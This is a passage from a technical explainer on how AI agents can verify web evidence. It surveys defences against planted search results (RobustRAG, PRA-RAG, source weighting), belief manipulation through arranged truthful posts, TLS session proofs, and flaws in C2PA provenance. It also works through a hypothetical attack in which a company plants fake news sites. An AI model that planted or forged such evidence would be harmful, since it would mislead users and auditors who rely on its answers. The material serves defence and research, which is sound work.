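The right answer is safe whenever its lead among the untouched passages is larger than the number of corrupted ones. With two corrupted passages, the untouched ones split 5 to 1, so the lead of 4 is large enough. With three, they split 4 to 1, and the lead of 3 is too small to guarantee the right answer. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

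New pages in a search usually push out the lowest-ranked results, which may not be the most useful ones. If the two passages that give no answer were ranked last, three planted pages would displace those two and at most one correct passage. The correct answer would still lead 6 to 4.

Simple voting fails when answers are free text, because a program would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It keeps the common keywords and has the model write a final answer from them without seeing the pages. For short answers, a keyword had to appear in at least three answers or a fifth of the answers that weren't "I don't know", whichever was fewer. One planted page therefore can't get its own keyword accepted if at least six pages produce an answer, but two planted pages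 can at these settings. Raising the threshold would stop them but would also remove more of the correct keywords.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 current-events questions from the RealtimeQA dataset, using ten Google results for each question and a small model, Mistral-7B. With no attack, the model answered 71% correctly with the defence and 69% without it. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that no single planted passage would make the answer wrong. They could prove this for 71% on a multiple-choice version, where answers are easy to count.

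The 38% is a lower bound. In tests with two known kinds of attack, RobustRAG still answered 72% of the questions correctly, while the undefended model answered 5% and 16% correctly. The proof has to cover every possible planted passage, so it can't guarantee correct answers to many questions that RobustRAG would still get right under real attacks. The provable share falls as more passages are planted, and it reaches zero when five of the ten are planted.

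The defence made answers take 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. It also can't combine facts from different pages, such as the two dates needed to work out George Harrison's age. Reading pages in groups of three would help, but each planted page would then spoil a whole group.

### A faster defence with a weaker guarantee

RobustRAG runs the model once for each page or group. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids these repeated runs by comparing the pages before the model answers. It turns each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the page's meaning. It then forms every possible set of three pages and looks for the set closest to more than half of all the sets. The model receives a weighted average of that set's embeddings instead of the text.

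The guarantee applies only if most sets contain no planted pages. Eight pages make 56 sets of three. If one page is planted, 35 of these sets exclude it, which is more than half. If two are planted, only 20 sets exclude both, so the guarantee no longer applies.

The table compares the two defences on Mistral-7B when about 20% of the eight retrieved pages were planted. "Attack success" is the share of questions for which the planted pages led to a wrong answer.

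| Defence | Natural Questions: correct | Attack success | HotpotQA: correct | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 46% | 17% | 48% |
| RobustRAG | 66% | 9% | 56% | 24% |
| PRA-RAG | 62% | 1% | 37% | 3% |

PRA-RAG answered in about 6 seconds on Natural Questions, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. With this model, it blocked more of the attacks than RobustRAG but got fewer answers right, especially on HotpotQA. With Vicuna-7B, another small model, it blocked more attacks and got more answers right.

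Tan and colleagues' proof is also less useful to a reader. RobustRAG's proof is about whether the answer is correct, while PRA-RAG's limits only how far the planted pages can move the combined embedding. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the average limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Texts 90 degrees apart have no similarity by this measure, so the proof allows a large change in meaning. Tan and colleagues also write that planted and clean pages need not be clearly separated in this space, but they later rely on such an assumption to argue that the chosen set reflects the clean pages.

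Averaging the pages also creates a problem for citations, because the model never receives the text of any one page. When Tan and colleagues gave the model the text of the three chosen pages instead, the attack success rate on Natural Questions rose from 1% to 9%.

### How many results an attacker can control

Both guarantees assume that the attacker controls only a limited number of results. Xiang and colleagues argue that this assumption is realistic for web search, since an attacker is unlikely to control all the top-ranked sites. Tan and colleagues add that planting many pages is expensive.

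These arguments are reasonable for a question like the name of the highest mountain, on which thousands of old pages agree, but much weaker for a question that few people have written about. An attacker only has to outnumber the other pages among ten results for one query. For a question about one candidate's plans in one Michigan district, a few new sites might be enough. Nothing about the open web keeps an attacker's pages in the minority, and the agent can't tell from the results whether they are.

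The vote also counts each copy separately. If the seven correct passages came from only three evidence roots, the fair count would be 3 to 1, and replacing one of those roots with a planted one would produce a tie. Removing copies before voting makes the count more accurate, but it also means fewer planted pages can overturn the result.

### Weighting sources by reputation

A system can also give more weight to sources that people have reason to trust. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple version for health questions. Retrieval software normally ranks pages by how similar they are to the question. They multiplied each page's similarity by a weight for its type of source:

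| Type of source | Weight |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organization's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User's post | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

The researchers chose these weights themselves. They ran ten queries on 120 documents, ten of which they had written to contain false or misleading medical claims. Weighting raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. But the share of planted documents fell only from 32% to 28%, or from 16 of the 50 places to 14. On two of the ten queries, more planted documents appeared with weighting than without it.

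That is a poor result for a test that strongly favoured the method by honestly labelling every planted document as AI-generated or user-generated. The researchers point out that an attacker could get around the weights by labelling a misleading page as a reliable source. The Kalamazoo Beacon's operators did something similar when they labelled its articles as news in the site's code.

Weights also penalize honest sources that are new or obscure. Suppose a resident of Averton counts the dark houses and publishes the result on her blog. If her page has a similarity of 0.90, its weighted score is 0.45. A national site's reprint of the newspaper article, with a similarity of 0.75, scores 0.56, so a copy ranks above the only page with a second evidence root. A new local newspaper that the software couldn't classify would do even worse than the blog.

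A developer could score individual facts instead of whole sites. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to break each document into short statements and rate how credible each one is. This can catch a page that is accurate except for one planted claim. But if a statement is about an event that happened after the model's training, the model has little to compare it with. Tan and colleagues make the same criticism of other defences that rely on what the model learned in training.

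Reputation can also affect the answer when no weights are assigned to the sources, because the model reads their names. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on twelve models, mostly with problems in arithmetic, logic and science. In each trial, they supplied a candidate answer and measured how far the model moved towards it. Cues about the source changed the size of that shift, independently of how plausible the model had already found the answer. A model can therefore give a claim extra weight because of its stated source, even though anyone can type a trusted name into a page.

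Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that labelling false search results as Reuters or Reddit made almost no difference. The effect probably depends on the task and on how the source is presented. A developer would want the model to trust a name only when something other than the page confirms it, and neither behaviour meets that standard.

Asking the model to be careful may not make it discount doubtful pages. In Kawada and Kellis's logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a candidate answer when asked to check it still adopted that answer 93% to 100% of the time when it was presented as evidence. So it's safer for the surrounding software to remove or label doubtful pages before the model answers than to rely on the model to discount them.

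### Misleading with true statements

An attacker can mislead a model using only true pages if the model will draw a false conclusion from them. Hu, He and colleagues tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), using 1,090 rumours from six news events. Their software selected truthful material about each event and arranged it into social media posts that suggested a rumour without stating it. Fourteen models then read the posts and judged whether they supported the rumour.

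Twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, posts about the siege of a Sydney café mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and the model concluded that there were 13 hostages, although the posts didn't establish that all 13 people were hostages. The test measured whether the models accepted claims that the posts didn't establish, so some of the accepted rumours may have been true.

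Having several agents judge the same posts helped little. When five agents voted, the majority accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge model that saw the posts and all five agents' reports accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. The agents had all read the same posts and could make the same unsupported inference, so their agreement added no evidence. RobustRAG's votes differ because each comes from a different page.

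The researchers also built a monitor that uses a model to label posts one at a time. Each label records whether the post would establish the claim if accurate, only makes it plausible, undermines it or is irrelevant. The monitor raises an alarm if the posts strongly promote the claim but none would establish it even if accurate. It did so for 144 of 158 arranged feeds and 7 of 158 ordinary feeds about the same events. Showing the monitor's assessment to four models improved their decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

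Much of this is a strict support check, applied to the conclusion instead of to each fact. Like reading pages separately, it makes a sound conclusion look unsupported if the conclusion needs two posts to establish it. The researchers arranged 80 feeds around claims that weren't rumours, and the monitor found a post that established the claim in only 38.8% of them. Many of the remaining feeds could set off a false alarm.

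### Planted pages in Averton

Suppose a company that sells generators wants the storm to look worse than it was. It sets up five websites styled as local news and publishes a differently worded story on each, claiming that 12,000 customers lost power. An agent's search now returns ten pages. The newspaper, the national site's reprint and the utility's page give the number as 4,200, the five new sites give it as 12,000, and two pages have no figure.

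| Way of counting | Support for 4,200 | Support for 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per page | 3 | 5 |
| Weights from the health study, with the new sites as "unknown" | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| The same weights, with the new sites as "established news" | 2.20 | 3.75 |
| One vote per root, if the agent misses the link between the new sites | 1 | 5 |
| One vote per root, if it finds the link | 1 | 1 |

RobustRAG's guarantee doesn't apply here because the planted pages outnumber the honest ones. Removing copies makes things worse unless the agent can also detect that the five new sites are connected. The weights give the right answer only if the sites' appearance doesn't lead the software to overrate them.

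The agent would do better to ask how each page's author could know the number. If the new sites don't identify who counted the customers, they have no evidence root and shouldn't count as support for the number. The company could respond by attributing the 12,000 to the utility, but the agent can check that claim against the utility's own page, provided it can tell that the page really comes from the utility.

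## Proving where data came from with signatures and session proofs

An agent that opens the utility's own page over https can tell that the page comes from the utility's server. Https uses an encryption protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security), which lets the agent's software confirm which server it has reached. But the agent's operator can't prove this to anyone else. If she shows an auditor a complete recording of the session, he has no more reason to believe it than a screenshot, because she could have written the utility's reply herself.

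### Why a recording of the session proves nothing

A TLS session starts with a handshake. The server presents a certificate, which links its web address to a public key, and signs part of the handshake with the matching private key. The client checks the signature, and the two sides compute a shared secret and derive session keys from it. For the rest of the session, the server encrypts its data with these keys and adds a message authentication code (MAC), a short code that only a holder of the right key can compute.

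The client has the same keys as the server. As with the HMAC codes in Basu's receipts, anyone who can check a code can also make one. The client can still trust the reply, because only the client and server have the keys and the client didn't write the reply itself. An auditor who wasn't part of the session can't rule out that the client wrote the reply.

If the outage API returned 4,200 and the operator wanted 42,000, she could change the number, compute a new MAC with the session key and encrypt the result. The forged recording would pass every check that the real one would. The server's signature in it is genuine but covers only the handshake, so it shows at most that somebody connected to the utility's server.

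Adding more cryptography after the session doesn't help. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) considers a client who publishes the encrypted session with a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it. The proof could show that the recording decrypts to a reply with a valid MAC, but this would also be true of a forged recording.

### Having the server sign its replies

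The simplest remedy is for the utility to sign each reply. Anyone can then check the signature, even years later, and nobody else has to take part in the session.

A server can sign individual messages or a whole session. *Signing HTTP Messages*, a 2019 draft by Cavage and Sporny, adds signatures to individual web requests and replies, and the internet's standards body has since adopted a standard for this called HTTP Message Signatures. TLS-N extends TLS so that the server signs the session using the certificate it already has. The client can redact parts of the session before showing it to others.

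The signature should cover the town and the time of the count as well as the number. If the utility signed only `customers_out: 4200`, anyone could present the number as a count for another town or night.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes something similar for the actions of AI agents, where the service that receives an agent's request attests to the receipt. This prevents the agent's operator from forging receipts, which she could do if her own runtime signed them.

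The main weakness is that the server's owner has to cooperate. Zhang and colleagues point out that TLS-level signing requires changing security-critical code on each server, and that the owner decides which data to sign. A utility might sign its outage counts but not a page about its billing errors, and a local newspaper may see no reason to sign anything.

Signed data feeds avoid this by having an intermediary sign the data instead of the website. Programs that run on a blockchain can't fetch web pages, so they rely on services called oracles to fetch data for them. An oracle's signature shows what the oracle reported, which may differ from what the website sent. A program can ask several oracles and require most of them to agree, which protects it against one dishonest oracle. But if all of them read the utility's API, they still have a single evidence root.

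### Fetching the page inside trusted hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that runs a program without letting the computer's owner read or change its memory. Town Crier, a 2016 system, fetches data by opening a TLS session from inside this area, then signs the result with a key that never leaves it. The owner can't forge a reply because she never has the keys.

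Town Crier needs no change to the website. Zhang and colleagues report that it took about 0.6 seconds for a task that took DECO roughly 20 times as long.

However, the reader has to trust the chip. In 2018, researchers published an attack called Foreshadow that extracted secret keys from Intel's version of this technology. If an attacker breaks into one chip, any passwords used in its sessions can leak too. Fetching the same data through several chips makes a false reply harder to pass off, but doesn't make such leaks less likely. Suitable hardware also isn't always available, as Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2020) point out in *A privacy-preserving oracle for TLS*.

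### Adding a second party to the session

DECO needs neither the server's cooperation nor special hardware. Two parties act together as the client: a *prover*, who wants to show what the server sent, and a *verifier*, who wants to be sure of it. The prover doesn't get the complete MAC key until she can no longer change the reply.

1. The prover and the verifier carry out the handshake together, and each gets one share of the MAC key.
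2. They jointly compute the MAC for the request, and the prover sends it to the server.
3. When the encrypted reply arrives, the prover sends a copy to the verifier, along with her share of the key. This is her *commitment*, which fixes the reply before she could have forged one.
4. The verifier gives the prover his share, and she checks the reply's MAC.
5. The prover shows the verifier all or part of the reply and proves that it matches her commitment.

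**Splitting the key.** In a normal handshake, the client and the server each choose a secret number and exchange values calculated from it. In DECO, the prover chooses s_P, the verifier chooses s_V and the server chooses s_S. G is a public point on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points can be added together. The server sends Y_S = s_S·G. The verifier gives the prover s_V·G, and she adds her own value and sends the sum to the server:

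Y = s_P·G + s_V·G

The server computes the shared secret as Z = s_S·Y, as it would with any client. The prover computes s_P·Y_S and the verifier computes s_V·Y_S, and these two shares add up to Z.

An example with ordinary numbers shows why this works. Let G = 5, s_S = 3, s_P = 4 and s_V = 6. The server sends 3 × 5 = 15, receives 20 + 30 = 50, and computes 3 × 50 = 150. The prover's share is 4 × 15 = 60 and the verifier's is 6 × 15 = 90, which add up to the same 150. Anyone could find these secrets by division, but nobody knows a practical way to do the equivalent on a suitable elliptic curve.

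The prover and verifier still have to turn Z into session keys without either of them seeing all of Z. They use two-party computation, which calculates a result from two parties' secret inputs without revealing either party's input to the other. The server has the complete key and communicates with them as it would with an ordinary client.

The commitment holds because a forged reply would need a valid MAC, and at step 3 the prover didn't have the key to make one. She gets the full key at step 4 and could then forge a reply, but it wouldn't match the encrypted copy she has already sent.

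With AES-GCM, a common type of encryption, somebody who knows the key can find a second key that decrypts the same encrypted text to a different message, and both messages pass the integrity check. When a session uses AES-GCM, the prover must therefore also commit to her share of the key before she learns the verifier's share.

**Showing only part of the reply.** If the data is public, the prover can hand over the encryption key, and the verifier can decrypt everything. For private data such as a bank statement, DECO lets the prover reveal only one line, or prove that the balance is above $1,000 without giving the amount.

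Proving that revealed text matches its encrypted version can take a lot of computation. With one older cipher, a TLS record has up to 1,024 blocks of data and three blocks of message authentication code (MAC). Proving the encryption of every block would take 1,027 encryption steps inside a zero-knowledge proof. DECO's prover reveals the text and proves the encryption of only the three MAC blocks. The verifier, who has the MAC key by then, recomputes the MAC from the revealed text and compares it with the proven one.

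Partial disclosure also makes fraud possible. Zhang and colleagues describe a customer, Bob, who sends his bank's support desk a message containing the text `"balance": $5000` and then opens his own pending messages. The bank's server has now sent him that text, so he can reveal only that part, with a valid proof, as if it were his balance. Similarly, a prover could reveal a count of 42,000 while hiding that it refers to the whole county. The proof therefore has to show where the revealed text appears in the reply's structure. To save work, the prover finds the relevant piece herself and proves only a few facts about it, such as that the number follows a label that appears only once.

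### What DECO costs

Zhang and colleagues measured DECO on a financial contract in which the winner proves that a share price reached a target without revealing the share or the target. They ran it with both computers in the same region, then with one in Ohio and the other in Oregon.

| Stage | Same region | Ohio and Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation before the session | 1.8 s | 13.5 s |
| Handshake and request | 0.5 s | 5.4 s |
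| Finding the relevant text | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Generating the zero-knowledge proof | 13.0 s | 13.0 s |

The reported totals of 13.77 and 18.64 seconds exclude the preparation because the two parties can do it before they know which site they will visit. Checking the proof took 0.01 seconds. Most of the time was spent hiding information. An agent quoting a public outage count doesn't need to do that, so it could skip the last two stages and finish in about half a second in one region or five seconds across the country, plus the preparation.

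These numbers don't apply directly to today's web. The experiment used TLS 1.2 with an older cipher that TLS 1.3 no longer allows. With AES-GCM, which both versions support, the online time for sending a request between Ohio and Oregon rose from 1.2 seconds for 256 bytes to 9.1 seconds for 2 kilobytes. The researchers designed a handshake for TLS 1.3 and expected similar speeds, but didn't build it.

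### Who can rely on a session proof

A verifier who took part in the session knows he didn't help the prover cheat, but nobody else can be sure of that. The prover and verifier together have every key that an ordinary client has, so if they collude, they can forge anything that an ordinary client could.

TLSNotary, an open-source project that develops software for session proofs, published *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* in June 2026. The article explains that in every current session-proof protocol, only the verifier who took part in the session gets proof that doesn't depend on trusting somebody else. Cryptographers call these *designated-verifier* protocols. Some people expect a proof that anyone can check without trusting anyone, perhaps because the protocols are commonly called zkTLS, where "zk" stands for zero-knowledge.

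If the people who need convincing can't be online during the session, a *notary* can act as the verifier for them. It signs an *attestation*, a statement that it took part in a genuine session with a specific server, along with commitments to the data. Anyone can check the signature later, but they have to trust that the notary didn't collude with the prover. The notary doesn't need to see the data, so the prover's privacy doesn't depend on the notary's honesty.

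For Averton, this means somebody has to arrange the proof on the night of the storm, because an engineer who has only a saved copy of the API's reply can't get a session proof for it a month later. If the company that runs the agent also runs the notary, the proof gives an outsider who distrusts the company no more assurance than a receipt signed by the company's own runtime.

A reader can reduce the risk by requiring attestations from several notaries. Suppose each of three notaries has a 5% chance of colluding with the prover, independently of the others. The chance that at least two do so is about 0.7%, so requiring two to agree is much safer than relying on one. As with news sites, this is true only if the notaries are independent.

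Using multiple notaries also works poorly for data that changes quickly. Each notary takes part in its own session, and an outage count may drop from one session to the next. Honest notaries could then attest to different numbers, so the reader would also have to compare the session times.

### Speed, TLS versions and use by agents

The prover and the verifier have to exchange data while the server waits, and the server may end the session if the exchange is slow. Early versions of TLSNotary were practical only for replies of a few kilobytes. *TLSNotary Updates*, a 2023 post by the project's technical lead, sinu, estimates that encrypting 4 kilobytes by the usual method of two-party computation would require the parties to exchange about 50 megabytes, even without protection against a party who breaks the rules.

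TLSNotary (2025) reported that a new proof method had reduced communication. TLSNotary (2026) reported that a version released in January was 8% to 16% faster than the previous one over cable, fibre and 5G.

In April 2026 the project also introduced a faster *proxy mode*, an approach that sinu's post had described and rejected. The verifier sits between the prover and the server and records the encrypted traffic. The prover has the full session keys, so it can encrypt the data without a joint computation with the verifier.

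The drawback is that the proof now depends on the verifier having a direct connection to the real server. A prover who could redirect that connection to her own computer could invent the reply, since she has all the keys. The verifier also learns which site she is visiting. TLSNotary's own *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) warns that the faster option is not always the better one.

TLSNotary's support for TLS 1.3 is incomplete. PSE, the group behind it, lists full support as paused on its roadmap and plans a version ready for regular use in the second half of 2026. TLSNotary published results for a first beta version in November.

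Software that supports only TLS 1.2 can still reach most websites, but not those that accept only TLS 1.3. *Thou Shall Not Pass* (2026) reports that 75.3% of surveyed websites support TLS 1.3, and that a larger share support TLS 1.2.

Researchers have begun to apply session proofs to AI agents. *VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes that an agent make its API calls together with a notary, so that people can check the results without trusting the computer that hosts the agent. The design assumes that the notary follows the protocol, though it may want to read the data.

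*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses how an agent processes data after it arrives. The system produces a zero-knowledge proof that the agent ran a particular program, so its operator can't secretly substitute another. The proof covers only what the program did with its input, so an operator who recorded that input alone could still have forged it.

For a public page, it is often easier to have an independent archive fetch the page on the same night and sign its own copy. Readers have to trust the archive, as they would a notary. As sinu's post explains, TLSNotary is best suited to private data that people can see only when logged in, such as the three emails from Alice in Basu's example, which no archive could fetch. A session proof is also useful when a site shows different visitors different things. One of DECO's test applications lets a shopper prove what price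 a website offered her.

### Content that carries its own history

A session proof shows which server sent a file, but not where the file was before that. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, developed a way to attach this history to the file.

The history is stored in a *manifest*, a signed block of data that travels with the file. It can list the camera or program that made the file, when and where it was made, and any later edits. The camera or editing program writes these statements, adds a hash of the file and signs the result. A program called a validator checks the signature, recomputes the hash and displays the statements.

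A camera could sign a photo when it takes it. Any later change to the signed part of the image would invalidate the hash, even if a newspaper had only compressed the photo for its website. The system therefore also allows looser links between a manifest and an image, such as a hash of the image's appearance or a hidden watermark. These survive compression, but attackers can sometimes craft a different image that matches.

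C2PA currently does little for an agent that reads ordinary web text. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) lists Photoshop and cameras from Nikon, Leica and Sony among the products that support it. Even if the newspaper's article had a manifest, the agent would usually receive only text extracted from the page. The hash covers the original file, so the runtime would have to check the manifest before extracting the text.

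### What C2PA's critics found

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (April 2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues summarize what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They found only two security claims in its specifications: a validator can detect changes to the manifest, and it can detect changes to the file outside an *exclusion range*, a set of bytes that the hash doesn't cover.

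Exclusion ranges let people remove or replace private information, such as a location, without invalidating the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts a photo's location in an excluded range. When the researchers changed the location in one photo, a validator displayed the false location without a warning.

They report several other problems:

- Nothing in the signed data refers to the time stamp, so an attacker can replace it without detection.
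- Validators don't have to check whether the owner of a key has revoked it. A photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validator still called the signature valid and another called it invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.
- Signatures can expire. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

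The researchers conclude that C2PA achieves none of five security goals, but they added three of those goals themselves, including protection for every byte of the file. Changing a location in an excluded range breaks one of the added goals, but not C2PA's own claim, which excludes those bytes. The failure to check for revoked keys is more serious because it undermines both of C2PA's claims. Anyone with a stolen key can write a new manifest that some validators will accept.

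Krawetz is also a long-standing critic of the system, but the examples are concrete enough for others to test. The researchers report that version 2.3 of the specifications and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

### A valid manifest with a false history

Even a perfect signature doesn't make the statements in a manifest true. Nemecek and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 AI-generated images. They put an invisible watermark in each one to mark it as AI-made, then signed two copies of it with different manifests. One manifest disclosed that an AI model had created the image, while the other misleadingly described an edit in a photo program and omitted the field for AI generation, which the specification makes optional.

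All 500 misleading manifests were cryptographically valid, and the watermark was still detectable in every image. The researchers submitted an example to a public C2PA validator, which doesn't check for watermarks. It described the image as edited by a person, but warned that the signer was unrecognized because the researchers had used their own certificate. They expect a certificate from a recognized company to remove this warning, but they didn't test that.

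They then wrote a program that reads both signals:

| | No valid manifest | Valid manifest |
|---|---|---|
| **No watermark found** | No evidence either way | The manifest is the only evidence |
| **AI watermark found** | The image is probably AI-made | Consistent if the manifest discloses AI, contradictory if it doesn't |

The program sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including copies that the researchers had compressed, cropped or processed to simulate screenshots. The perfect score is less impressive because they had made every image themselves with one unusually robust watermark. If an attacker removed the watermark, the misleading manifest would remain with nothing to check it against. Nemecek and colleagues consider that case more dangerous because their program can't detect it.

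### A signed reply about Averton

If the utility signs its API's reply, including the town and the time, and the agent's runtime stores the signed reply, an auditor can confirm that the utility reported 4,200 customers without power in Averton that night. The table shows how well this protects a reader from different errors.

| What goes wrong | Does checking the signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The agent's operator changes 4,200 to 42,000 | Yes |
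| The operator presents last year's reply as new | Yes, if the reader checks the signed time |
| A site with a similar name imitates the utility | Only if the reader knows the utility's real address or key |
| An intruder changes the number in the utility's database before the server signs it | No |
| The utility counts one district twice | No |

A session proof has the same limits. DECO's formal guarantee assumes an honest server and treats its response as the truth.

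The imitation site is a problem because a signature identifies a key or a web address, and somebody has to know who owns it. In the earlier example of planted pages, the company selling generators could get certificates for all five of its false news sites and put a valid signature on every article. But it couldn't produce a reply signed by the utility with the number 12,000, so an agent that knew to ask for one would expose the company's claim that the figure came from the utility.

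A signature also protects the reader if the utility later changes its account. If the utility claimed it had never reported more than 2,600 customers without power, the signed reply would show otherwise.

The signature adds very little evidence that 4,200 customers really had no power. In the earlier example, a reader who heard the figure directly from the utility was 50% confident in it, while one who read it in a single newspaper was 46% confident. A signed reply raises the second reader's confidence to 50%, but can't raise it any further.

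## Choosing when to accept a claim, and who does the checking

A claim can pass one check and fail another, so a developer needs a rule for when to accept it. The rule should depend on how likely it is that every step from the source to the final sentence is correct, and on how much harm a mistake would do.

### How likely the whole chain is to hold

Suppose that the stored copy of a page is genuine with probability 0.99, and that the source is right with probability 0.95. Suppose also that a citation which passes the judge model supports its sentence with probability 0.918, as in the earlier worked example, where 643 of 700 passing claims had support. If the three are independent, all of them hold with probability:

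0.99 × 0.918 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

If a report makes ten such claims, all of which passed their checks, and their errors are independent, the probability that all ten are correct is 0.863¹⁰, or about 0.23, even though on average only 1.4 of them are wrong.

These numbers measure whether the cited evidence is a good reason to believe the claim. An unsupported claim may still be true. If half the claims with a broken chain are true, then about 93% of all the claims are true, and the probability that all ten are true is 0.49.

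Shared errors change the result for ten claims. If all ten cite one article that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, they depend on a single record and a single source. The probability that all ten hold is then 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.918¹⁰, or about 0.40. The average number of failures is still 1.4, but if the article is wrong, all ten claims lose their support. A judge model that tends to misread pages in the same way as the writing model is a worse problem, because 0.918 would then be too high for every claim.

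The same arithmetic shows which link is most worth improving.

| Improvement | One claim holds | Ten claims hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| The record is certainly genuine | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| The source is certainly right | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| The page certainly supports the sentence | 0.94 | 0.54 |

With these assumptions, having someone read the cited pages carefully helps much more than adding signatures. But the 0.95 is the least certain of the three numbers. The doubtful reader in the earlier Averton example was only 50% confident in the utility's figure, and using 0.5 instead of 0.95 gives a single claim a 0.45 probability of holding.

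### What to require before accepting a claim

Checking every claim as thoroughly as possible would make most answers too slow and expensive. A reasonable rule is to check claims more thoroughly when the stakes are higher.

| Use | Require | Main cost | If a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes answer, such as telling a resident how bad the storm was | A stored record of the page and a pass from the judge model | A fraction of a second for the record, and one judge call per claim | Weaken the claim or drop it |
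| Published report on the storm | Also, a person who reads the source for each important claim, and either two evidence roots or wording that names the only one | Roughly two hours for 100 short claims, at the AIS annotators' fastest average of 73 seconds each | Search again, then weaken or drop the claim |
| Automatic action, such as sending generators to Averton | Also, data straight from the utility's server, a recent time stamp and a second measurement | Arranging the second measurement before the storm, and some delay | Don't act, and ask a person |

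The program that sends the generators can query the utility over HTTPS, so it needs a signed reply or a session proof only if someone else, such as an insurer, will later want evidence.

The developer can also calculate how probable a claim has to be before the program should act on it. Let B be the benefit of acting if the claim is true, L the loss from acting if it's false, and p the probability that it's true. Acting is better than doing nothing if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means p has to exceed L / (B + L).

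Suppose that sending generators at once saves $30,000 if the power is out and wastes $5,000 if it isn't. The program should send them if p, the probability that the claim of an outage is true, is above 0.14, so 0.86 is easily enough. An insurance program that would lose $1 million by paying out on a false claim, and save $10,000 by paying a true one without human review, should skip the review only if p is above 0.99. A claim with a probability of 0.86 should therefore go to a person. Using 0.86 for p is cautious because it is the probability that the claim's warrant is sound, and some claims without a sound warrant are also true.

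### What to do when a check fails

The right response depends on which check failed. If the software has no record that the agent opened a cited page, it can fetch the page and test it. If the page supports only part of a sentence, the agent should narrow the sentence to that part, for example by replacing "homes" with "customers". If all the sources lead back to the utility, adding "the utility said" is usually enough for a report, because checking that the newspaper quoted the utility correctly is much easier than checking the utility's count. If two sources with separate evidence disagree, the report should give both numbers.

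When a claim fails the check, the simplest response is to drop it, but about a quarter of the claims that the judge rejected in the worked example did have support. Dropping every rejected claim would remove the supported ones too, perhaps including the one fact the reader needed.

Searching again raises the chance of accepting an unsupported claim. The judge in that example wrongly passes 20% of unsupported claims. If its errors are independent and an agent keeps trying new pages for a claim that none of them supports, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, after three pages and 67% after five. The software should therefore limit the number of attempts and have a person or a different judge test any replacement citation. More searching can also hurt the rest of a report, since support fell as agents made more tool calls in the audit by Onweller and colleagues.

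### Whether readers open the sources

If a developer leaves the checking to readers, they will probably open few of the cited links. The best evidence comes from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), for which Pew Research Center researchers recorded the browsing of 900 US adults, with their consent, in March 2025. The panel made 91,121 visits to Google search pages, and about 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of their visits to pages that had one.

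The true rate may be a little higher, because the researchers counted only the first three cited links and collected the search pages in April, when some overviews may have cited different sources. Many searches also don't need checking. But people clicked ordinary results less often too, on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits with an overview and 16% without. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for the person and the type of question, although this kind of study can't prove that the overviews caused them.

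People may not open many sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. They paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. This evidence is preliminary because the sample was small and the systems date from July 2025.

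In their experiment with relevant and random citations, Ding and colleagues randomly assigned 303 people to groups. Each person asked a chatbot ten of their own questions and rated their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. The random citations came from earlier participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant.

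The evidence that even random citations raise trust is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the main analysis, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but random ones reduced that gain by 0.27. The paper doesn't separately test the remaining gain of about 0.13. When people had checked the random citations, they trusted the answers slightly less than answers with no citations (7.55 against 7.73), though this difference could be due to chance. The analysis also treats about ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

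Participants checked citations for 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had any. Checking meant hovering over a citation number to see the web address, so even fewer can have read the page. Of the 101 people who saw five citations, 59 checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one citation. Those who uncovered a random citation didn't trust later answers noticeably less.

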